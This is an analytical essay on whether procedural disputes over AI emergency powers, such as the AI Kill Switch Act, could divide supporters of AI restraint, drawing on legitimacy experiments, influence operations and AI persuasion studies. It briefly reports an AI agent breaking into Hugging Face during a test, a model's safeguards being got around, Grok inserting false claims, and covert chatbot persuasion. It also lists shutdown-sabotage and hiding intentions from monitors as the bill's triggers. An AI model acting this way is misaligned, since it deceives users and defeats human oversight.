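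People were more willing to accept the process if they knew the reasoning behind the decision, even if they had not seen the meeting. Representatives who decided behind closed doors and then carefully explained why could gain a good deal of acceptance. Full openness improved on this only when the debate shown was close to ideal, with respectful and rational arguments. Real political bargaining is often not like that, so the EU might gain less acceptance by broadcasting a trilogue than by publishing a good written explanation afterwards.

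This supports Majone's demand that regulators give reasons, and somewhat strengthens the case for secret drafting. But it does not answer Elizabeth Warren's objection, because people who get an explanation only after the decision can no longer change the text.

Openness may work less well in emergencies. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) argues that openness is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs over human life or well-being. One reason may be that people find it offensive even to discuss some trade-offs. Suppose a health agency publishes minutes in which officials weigh 200 expected deaths against €5 billion in lost output. Even if the officials did exactly what they should, the minutes may anger people who would have accepted a short statement about "balancing risks". None of these experiments varied whether officials were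 using emergency powers, so it is plausible but untested that the finding extends from life-and-death decisions to emergency measures.

People's reactions to information about procedures also depend on the institution. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations?* describes an experiment in which information about procedures and performance affected people's confidence in economic bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but not in the UN's climate body. The researchers suggest that people may trust the climate body because of its cause, whereas the IMF's aims are more controversial. Juhl and Hilpert's respondents, by contrast, punished secrecy in environmental talks as much as in trade talks. However, they were rating a particular agreement, and people who trust an institution because of its cause may not accept every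 agreement made for that cause.

In Finnish experiments, involving university researchers could make a decision seem more legitimate, while involving a think tank had about the same effect as leaving the matter to the government. An emergency body that wants to use experts to make its decisions seem more legitimate would therefore have to choose them carefully.

### What happens outside a survey

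Most participants in these experiments were reacting to a few sentences about a hypothetical event, though this may matter less than one would think. Juhl and Hilpert cite a study that compared survey experiments with people's real behaviour and found that most designs matched that behaviour well. One design with an unrepresentative student sample did not, which is a reason for caution about the Swedish school experiments, but results from the national sample were much the same as those from the students.

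Surveys also draw people's attention to procedure. Respondents who read that the talks were secret had little else to think about, while most citizens never learn how a law was made. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate how much procedure affects people's acceptance of ordinary decisions.

The evidence that Esaiasson and colleagues review suggests that people would care less about the process if their jobs or health depended on the outcome. In survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, the procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. Other research has found that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome care little about whether the process was fair.

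A more serious gap is that these experiments don't test repeated exposure. Each participant saw one decision or a handful, but a voter may hear about closed procedures for twenty years. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust in the authorities over time, even if they do little to make people accept any one decision. If so, unfair procedures could gradually erode that trust. A single experiment or a survey that follows people for only a few weeks would miss this effect.

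Finally, in most of these experiments no politician told the participants what to think about the process. Esaiasson, Arnesen and Werner (2022), in *How to be Gracious about Political Loss*, came closest to testing this, though they studied leaders who calm people down. The University of Gothenburg's *Good loser messages support democracy* explains that some participants read that the leader of the main opposition party thought a decision was bad. Others also read that the leader had confidence in the fairness of the process.

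In a Norwegian version, the vote of confidence raised the average fairness rating among winners and losers combined by 0.25 or 0.35 from 3.74, depending on its wording. The complaint alone made no clear difference, according to the online appendix, *Chapter 7 Main effects*. Another part of the appendix, *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, covers a different experiment and only the people who had lost. Neither message clearly changed their willingness to accept the decision or comply with it, but the estimates were imprecise. The complaint could have changed acceptance by anything from a fall of about 0.7 to a rise of about 0.25.

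These leaders complained about the decision but never claimed that anyone had rigged it. Since praise from a leader can make a process seem fairer, an accusation could well make it seem less fair. It is much less certain that an accusation would also make people reject a decision they had wanted, because even the Swedish students who watched an experimenter rig their vote cared more about what happened to the money.

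## What influence campaigns have done with existing grievances

In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. It named the operation "Data Center Bandwagon". According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans from various backgrounds, and posted short comments and cartoons on X.

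The operators chose a complaint that many Americans already had. PJM, which manages the power grid in much of the eastern United States, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future years. The auction for 2027–28 hit the maximum price and still fell short of PJM's reliability target. The operators linked to real news stories about capacity prices and argued that ordinary families were paying for the electricity AI used.

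OpenAI found that the posts had no "meaningful breakout", meaning they hardly spread beyond the operators' own accounts, and saw no sign that the posts had shifted public opinion. Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

On 27 August X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, roughly 200 of which had posted about AI and energy (Walker, 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then searched for an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He also recognised some of the posts from OpenAI's June report. "No real humans saw these posts about data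 centers," he said (TNW, *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*). His search would have missed posts without the hashtag, so it does not establish the reach of all 200 accounts. X's own announcement got 3.2 million views, probably many times more than the operators' posts did.

Low reach is normal for such networks. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, who used to analyse these operations at Stanford, recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent got no likes, although the most successful tweet drew about 31,000 reactions. DiResta also complains that X published no engagement figures for the 2026 accounts and did not say what the other 199,800 were doing.

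OpenAI and the owner of X both depend on data centres, so one might expect them to exaggerate foreign involvement in the opposition. This makes OpenAI's low estimate of the operation's impact more believable. Investigators may still miss the best-hidden operations. Linvill told NPR that he could not rule out quiet Chinese payments to influencers, though he thought China had no need to make them.

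### Opposition that was already there

Americans were turning against local data centres before, during and after the January posts.

| Poll | Date | Opposed to a data centre nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | 42% |
| Heatmap | About February 2026 | 51% |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% |
| Gallup | May 2026 | 71% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% |

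The Heatmap figures come from TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* cites the one poll that differs from the rest, a Harvard/MIT survey in which 40 per cent supported data centres in their area and 32 per cent opposed them. But both organisations that repeated their question found a steep rise in opposition, and all of Annenberg's 12-point increase came after the posts that Linvill found. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents oppose local data centres.

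Half of the data-centre opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the strain on water, energy and the environment, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*. Others mentioned quality of life or higher costs. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data-centre construction in August and told Fox News he had done so after listening to constituents. He thought China was trying to influence the debate, but said its efforts had nothing to do with his decision.

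The operation is a poor test of whether someone trying to divide people can enlarge a procedural grievance, because the operators wrote about electricity bills and hardly at all about how officials approve data centres. They also didn't try to split the opponents of data centres from one another, but joined the larger side of an argument and added almost nothing to it.

### The accusation of foreign influence

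In Box Elder County, Utah, hundreds of people protested in May 2026 against the approval of the Stratos Project, a data centre planned for 40,000 acres. They said officials had pushed it through without properly consulting the public. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the project's lead investor, responded that he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit, according to Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*.

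One of the groups he named, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years. It has filed a lawsuit for five residents who say nobody adequately consulted them.

Richards, writing in Tech Policy Press, argues that claims of foreign influence go beyond the evidence and make dissent "easier to dismiss". His main example is a report by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. He finds that nearly everything in it was foreign media or accounts translating and reposting the work of American journalists and researchers, such as thermal images of data centres that PBS had broadcast. Alethea told him that it did not try to measure impact in the report, but it warned there that the activity could lead to stalled permits and "radicalized opposition" if nobody stopped it.

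Others take the foreign role more seriously. *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have "aggressively amplified" the opposition while China subsidises data centres at home. In *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center*, Catenacci (2026) wrote in November that a chapter of a Marxist-Leninist party with links to China had helped a residents' coalition near Atlanta. Masley (2026) accepts in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that fringe groups with a pro-Beijing funder have helped block projects in one or two places.

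Groups that turn up at council meetings are a more serious concern than social media accounts nobody reads. But the funding of a resident's allies does not show that she is insincere about noise or her electricity bill, or that she is wrong to say the council never consulted her.

Accusing opponents of working for a foreign government can deepen a split even if that government's influence campaign achieved nothing. If a resident complains that officials ignored her on one decision and the developer replies that she is working for Beijing, she also has reason to believe that he and the officials who agree with him will never accept her objections as genuine. She cannot easily clear herself, because it is hard to prove that no foreign money reached anyone on her side.

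The accusation also strains relations among the opponents. A conservative farmer and a progressive campaign group may both want to stop a data centre. Once someone calls the group a Chinese front, the farmer has to decide whether to keep campaigning alongside it. If he leaves, the coalition has split over who belongs to it, even though both still oppose the data centre. Someone trying to divide the opposition could achieve this with an influence operation that persuaded no one, as long as others exposed and exaggerated it. DiResta similarly notes that after 2016, some on the American left dismissed real opponents as "Russian bots".

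The accusation seems to have failed, at least in Utah. Alliance for a Better Utah mocked it in a fundraising video, and O'Leary agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state Senate raised concerns. Opposition to data centres across the country remained bipartisan up to the November elections (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere*). The accusation could plausibly break up a coalition, but this episode does not show that happening.

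### The migration compact and the Belgian government

In Belgium, a dispute over the UN's Global Compact for Migration broke up a governing coalition, and politicians acting under their own names were mostly responsible. The compact sets out 23 shared objectives for governments. It is not legally binding, and it affirms each country's right to decide its own migration policy. Diplomats negotiated it in New York in the first half of 2018, and drafts were online from February. Few voters noticed when the diplomats settled the text in July.

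That September, far-right activists in Austria and Germany began an online campaign of petitions and videos. Some falsely claimed that the compact would create a human right to migrate. On 31 October the Austrian government, a coalition of conservatives and the far-right Freedom Party, announced that it would not join. Several other governments then withdrew or hesitated.

Belgium's prime minister, Charles Michel, told the UN in September that his country would support the compact. His largest coalition partner, the Flemish nationalist N-VA, raised no public objection, although one of its politicians was in charge of asylum and migration. In the October local elections, the N-VA lost ground and Vlaams Belang, a party further to the right, gained. The N-VA then came out against the compact, arguing that judges might use the non-binding text to limit what Belgium could do.

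This turned a distant negotiation into a quarrel over who controls Belgian migration policy. The argument had some basis, since courts sometimes consult non-binding texts when they interpret the law. The N-VA's online advertising was cruder. It included images of veiled women, and the party withdrew it within a day and apologised.

On 6 December the Belgian parliament backed the compact by 106 votes to 36. The N-VA's ministers left the government that weekend, and Michel went to Marrakesh and endorsed the compact anyway. He resigned on 18 December, when his minority government faced a vote of no confidence. The next day Belgium voted for the compact at the UN, where it passed by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions.

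The dispute brought down a government without changing its policy. The compact fared worse elsewhere in Europe, where eight EU governments voted against it or abstained. The N-VA does not seem to have benefited from the dispute. Its vote share fell from about 20 to 16 per cent in the May 2019 federal election, while Vlaams Belang's rose from under 4 to about 12.

Nobody has shown how much covert accounts contributed. A German firm, Botswatch, said bots had written 28 per cent of the tweets about the compact, but critics objected that it had not published a method others could check. Whatever the true share, the Austrian cabinet and the N-VA's leaders openly made the decisions that mattered. Unlike the operators on X, they had followings and the power to leave a government or keep a country out of an agreement. The campaign against the WHO's pandemic texts likewise became government policy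 only when elected politicians adopted it.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Someone trying to divide people could use an AI model to hold a patient conversation with each person they want to influence, which is not possible with a cartoon on X. Researchers have tested this on a large scale.

| What the AI did | People in the comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Argued openly about one of 707 political issues | 76,977 UK adults | Opinions moved by 9.4 points out of 100 on average |
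| Openly urged people to sign a real petition | 14,779 UK adults, in two studies | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed |
| Argued openly about a basic income, once | 1,406 US voters | 21 percentage points more people took its side |
| Slipped in arguments about a basic income over eight weeks | 2,566 US voters | 1 percentage point, not clearly different from zero |

The first row comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after discussing an issue with one of 19 models for about nine minutes. Those who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move the average person by 15.9 points. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect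 remained a month later.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, but about 30 per cent of the claims from the most persuasive versions were wrong, compared with 16 per cent on average. Someone using a procedural grievance to divide people might not need to accept that loss of accuracy. The text of the Pacific trade agreement really was kept in guarded reading rooms and published late, which sounded bad enough without embellishment.

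In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. Participants who chose to sign one of eight real petitions had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

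This second pattern is more worrying for a coalition because it suggests that AI could do the kind of mobilising Bartels described, for example by getting members who already dislike a procedure to sign a statement against their own allies' bill. However, breaking with allies can have much more serious consequences than signing a petition.

All these participants had agreed to talk to a persuasive chatbot for money. To study more ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into groups. In one group, the assistant argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other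 groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. This is partly because the assistant had few chances to argue covertly. It raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But among people who received the arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only about 0.09 points, so a passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

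Timing might also favour the open conversation, since participants gave their opinions immediately after it, while many had heard the covert arguments weeks earlier. If its effect faded as fast as the effects in the 2025 experiments, about 0.2 of the 0.49 points would remain after a month, still roughly four times the covert effect.

Users also rated the covertly persuasive assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A less restrained attempt would be easier to spot. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

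### What a divider would still need

These results suggest that a divider is good at persuading people once it has their attention but bad at getting it. Suppose one in a hundred people it approaches agrees to a real conversation (an invented figure), and each conversation has the larger petition effect, about 20 percentage points. The divider would have to approach 100,000 people to gain 200 signatures. AI makes the approaches cheap, but it also makes them easier for platforms to detect in bulk.

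A company or an AI system that controlled a popular assistant would not have to approach anyone. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this and found little effect, but they used one restrained instruction on one subject for eight weeks. They did not train the model to be more persuasive, and their participants knew they were in a study. A determined company might have a larger effect. However, the study used a subject on which opinions should be easy to move, so an attempt to divide people could have less effect on a question they already feel strongly about.

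Even a large change of opinion might not break a coalition. In Belgium, 106 of the 150 members of parliament supported the compact, but the government fell because one party's leaders, afraid of losing voters to a rival, pulled out. Someone trying to cause such a break would have to change how party leaders judge that risk, perhaps by making them overestimate how much their supporters cared about the procedure. A few thousand noisy accounts might do this without persuading any voters, if politicians mistook them for the public.

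The chatbot experiments cannot show whether that would work. Their participants talked to one model in private, with no ally to answer the model and no party leader to follow. The researchers measured signatures, donations and support for policies, but not whether people would stop working with others who wanted the same thing.

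## AI emergency procedures and whether they could divide the public

Whether an argument over procedure could split the people who want AI restrained depends partly on the procedure. American officials already have a blunt one in export controls, which the Commerce Department placed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic, in June 2026. Anthropic said the department had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

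Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Critics of a purpose-built shutdown power therefore have to compare it with the existing export-control power, much as critics of fast track have to consider what presidents do without it. None of the purpose-built powers that American politicians proposed in 2026 had become law by early December.

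### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to cut off particular users or shut down the whole system.

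The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these events would count, as long as it happened outside structured testing:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
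- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario")

The loss-of-control trigger is much wider than the others. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) described it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition does not require any risk. Read literally, it might cover a chatbot that flatters its users more than its developer wanted. An order would have to be "proportionate" to the incident, which probably rules out a shutdown for flattery, but the secretary would be the first to decide what is proportionate.

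The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million.

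A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives no such right to a hospital or a small firm that relied on the model. The secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. An order would have no expiry date, and Congress would not vote on it.

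The secretary could act only after an incident, although the sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". If tests showed that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, the secretary could not use this power to keep it off the market. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the break-in itself took place on another company's computers, outside any controlled environment, but that question would be hard to settle in the first hours of an emergency.

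In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats in January.

### California's recommendations and the other federal bills

On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a plan in which the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs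 its own successor without human input. Four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services advised on the report.

According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), state officials could shut down systems "they deem dangerous". That standard is vague, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a piece for corporate risk managers, objects to undefined triggers in the new proposals. It asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. California can still answer these questions because the legislature has not yet turned the recommendations into law. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

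Three broader proposals are before Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials could stop one without waiting for an incident. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which makes it more like ordinary regulation than an emergency procedure.

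### The secret testing framework

The public cannot read the federal government's procedure for reviewing new AI models. In early June, President Trump ordered agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models, the most capable ones. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, called the order "light-touch".

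The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. In August it previewed the framework to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In early September more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to release the text (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, led the letter. The signatories argued that secrecy entrenched the largest AI companies because their smaller rivals had to work without knowing the rules. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the text.

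The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy in a testing programme makes sense. If reviewers published their test questions, developers could train a model to answer them. A full account of the tests would also show a hostile government which abilities American officials fear most and which they cannot yet detect. Companies might share less about an unreleased model if a competitor could obtain that information through a records request.

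These are good reasons to withhold test questions, detailed results and company data, but much weaker ones for withholding who reviews a model, how long a review takes and what happens when a model does badly. Officials could publish that information separately. The August preview further weakens the case for secrecy because some of the companies under review have seen the rules, so secrecy mainly keeps the rules from competitors, researchers and the public. Elizabeth Warren made a similar objection to the secrecy of the Pacific trade agreement.

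The framework is voluntary, so its secrecy is less serious than that of a secret law. But the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could restrict a model by other means, so a company might not feel free to decline.

### One official or a fast vote

Unlike fast track, which insulates the making of a law, the shutdown proposals mostly insulate its use. Legislators can debate and amend the bills in the ordinary way, and officials would then act quickly under the resulting laws.

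| Procedure | Secrecy | Delegation | Ban on amendments | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track, for comparison | High during the talks | Moderate: the president negotiates, Congress decides | Yes | Yes, for Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Moderate: users and Congress learn of an order, but company information stays confidential | High: one cabinet secretary decides | None on the bill, but no vote on an order | Short for the company's appeal, none for ending an order |
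| California's recommendations | Undecided | High: state officials decide | None on a future bill | Immediate shutdown, with the rest undecided |
| Bills for a Commerce Department regulator | Depends on the final rules | High: a regulator decides | None on the bills | Few that would speed up a decision |
| White House testing framework | High | High: executive agencies wrote it | Outsiders cannot propose changes to a text they cannot read | 1 August for writing it |

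A fast vote in Congress lets 535 elected members from both parties make the final decision. The Secretary of Homeland Security is one person, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Under the bill, members of Congress could overturn an order only by passing a new law, which the president could veto.

If a single official holds the power to order a shutdown, public anger is also more likely to follow party lines. In a Pew Research Center survey from September 2025, 26 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats said they trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time. Trust is usually higher in the president's party, so the same shutdown could anger mainly Democrats under Trump and mainly Republicans under a Democratic successor. Neither party knows who will hold the power when it is needed, which might encourage both to add some checks but could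 also persuade them not to create it.

If the secretary announced that a model had concealed its intentions, few voters could judge the claim for themselves, and the bill would exempt the company's nonpublic information from public-records requests. In Gratton and Lee's model of mistrust, voters in this position sometimes turn against officials who were right. The secretary could reduce this risk by publishing as much of the evidence as possible soon after a shutdown, when attackers could no longer use the model.

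### Reactions to emergency powers

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that fear of AI catastrophe could normalise emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs". This warning applies more to a power to act against whatever officials consider dangerous than to the Kill Switch Act, which requires an actual incident, though three of the act's four triggers require no harm to anyone. Some governors kept their emergency powers for a long time during the pandemic, which also gives the warning some support.

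The New American, the conservative magazine that had attacked the Pacific trade agreement, also covered the bill. Dragu (2026), in *Congress Wants a Kill Switch for Rogue AI*, wrote that it "gives the federal government the power to shut down AI models". That is accurate, and a supporter could recommend the bill in the same words, but a reader who already distrusts Washington may take them as an objection.

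Organised supporters of AI restraint have welcomed the bill. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists endorsements from leaders of the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The endorsers include a former Democratic congressman, Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and a Republican strategist, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who helped organise the Tea Party movement.

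Steinhauser and Bernie Sanders also both criticized Trump's June order on voluntary testing. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes Steinhauser as saying that AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily" and Sanders as saying that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Both wanted the government to have more power over the companies than the order gave it.

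### What the polls show

The public tends to agree with these campaigners. An October 2026 AP-NORC report is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The figure was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans.

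Many of the same people must distrust those who would apply the rules. In another 2025 survey, Pew found that 62 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. If Gallup's 80 per cent and Pew's 62 per cent both hold for the whole population, at least 42 per cent of adults want the rules and doubt the government's ability to regulate, because the two groups add up to 142 per cent. (The surveys asked different people, so this is a rough figure.)

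That overlap is the best evidence that emergency procedures could divide the public, but people with this kind of distrust need not oppose a shutdown power. Pew also found that 58 per cent of respondents were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. Much of the distrust seems to be a fear of weak officials rather than powerful ones. None of these questions covered an emergency order by a single official, and respondents might answer differently if that official belonged to a party they disliked.

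### Whether a dispute over procedure could split support

Suppose 70 per cent of the public favour restraining AI, and 30 of those 70 points come from people who distrust elites. If a third of this distrustful group defect because they dislike the procedure, support falls by 10 points to 60 per cent. Two-thirds of them would have to leave before support fell to half. (These numbers are invented.)

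Losing a third of the distrustful supporters would be a large drop. In Juhl and Hilpert's German experiment, secrecy reduced the number of people supporting a popular environmental agreement by about a quarter, and everyone in the relevant group had just read about the secrecy. If only one in five of the distrustful supporters heard about a dispute over an AI emergency procedure, and a third of those stopped supporting it, overall support would fall by 2 points, to 68 per cent. The Swedish experiments suggest an even smaller loss when people know the outcome and want it.

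A small loss of support can matter more in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. If 65 senators support a bill and six withdraw their support over its procedure, the other side can block it, even if public support has not changed.

The most damaging kind of split would not require anyone to change their view of AI. Suppose 70 of 100 senators want an emergency shutdown power. Of those, 40 prefer to let the secretary act alone, and 30 prefer that a judge approve each order first. If each camp votes against the other's bill, the two versions get 40 and 30 votes, and neither passes. If both camps accept the other version as second best, either one passes with 70. Each camp prefers the same procedure in both cases, but in the first it would rather have no shutdown power than accept the other camp's version.

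Anyone trying to create division would therefore have to get members of Congress to treat a preference as a condition for voting yes, as Joe Manchin treated having a say in the trade talks in 2015. Leaders whom members follow or fear could do this far more easily than an anonymous account could.

People who want AI restrained can also distrust the procedure for opposite reasons. One person may fear that officials will protect the companies, perhaps because the companies helped write the rules. Another may fear that officials will abuse a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike. Both would want a published framework, but they might disagree about appeals. The first might see a company's right to go to court as a loophole for rich companies, while the second would probably insist on it.

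Secrecy has so far united critics more than it has divided them. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the Kill Switch Act in July and demanded publication of the testing framework in September, so a group can support a fast shutdown power and still resent a secret procedure. However, this evidence comes from organisations whose staff follow AI policy professionally. The letter's signatories also had to give up very little, since nobody who wants AI restrained loses anything when the White House publishes a document. A better test would be whether they still opposed secrecy if they had to accept it to get a policy they wanted.

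An argument over who should decide looks more likely to divide the public, because states and the federal government both want to regulate AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu accepts national rules but would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. Someone who trusts California's government more than the federal government could want AI restrained and still oppose such a bill.

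Trahan has since tried to settle that dispute by revising the bill. In November she published a summary of the new version, which would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. The sponsors could make this change because the bill was still open to amendment. They might have lost supporters by presenting it as a finished package.

Newsom's announcement could still make the question more partisan. He used it to attack Trump for a "reckless failure" to oversee AI, and many people expect him to run for president in 2028. A Republican who likes the federal bill might be reluctant to support a similar power in California, especially since a shutdown there could affect users in other states. That reluctance would come more from partisanship than from objections to the procedure, but someone trying to divide the public would not need to distinguish between them.

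### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Reporting rules, as well as democratic checks, could delay an emergency response. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to report it. A safeguard that took two hours would add little to a delay that long, but it would matter a great deal if officials already knew about the incident and a model was copying itself to new computers.

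| Safeguard | In the AI Kill Switch Act? | Delay to the first order |
|---|---|---|
| Published triggers | Yes, though one is very broad | None if the event clearly fits |
| Debate and amendment before the crisis | Yes, until the bill passes | None |
| Expiry date | No | None |
| Prompt later vote in Congress | No | None |
| Court review after the order | Yes, but with no deadline for a ruling | None unless the court suspends the order |
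| Opposition members in the deciding body | No | Probably minutes to hours |

Publishing the triggers for emergency powers lets people object to a rule before anyone uses it. Officials can also cite the triggers when a company claims it was singled out. But nobody can list every future emergency, and it is already unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would count. A partial answer is to write narrow triggers for a full shutdown and broader ones for milder steps, such as slowing a system down or suspending some of its users. The secretary could then act on an unfamiliar event without claiming that it fits a definition written for something else.

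A long debate on the bill would take no time away from responding to a crisis, but it would leave the country without the power for longer. If Congress passed the bill in the lame-duck session, opponents could easily complain that defeated and retiring members were able to vote on it weeks before their successors arrived. Lieu could answer that the text had been public since July and that he and Moran had introduced it together. A few open hearings and votes on amendments would strengthen that answer and give legislators a chance to fix the definition of a covered incident.

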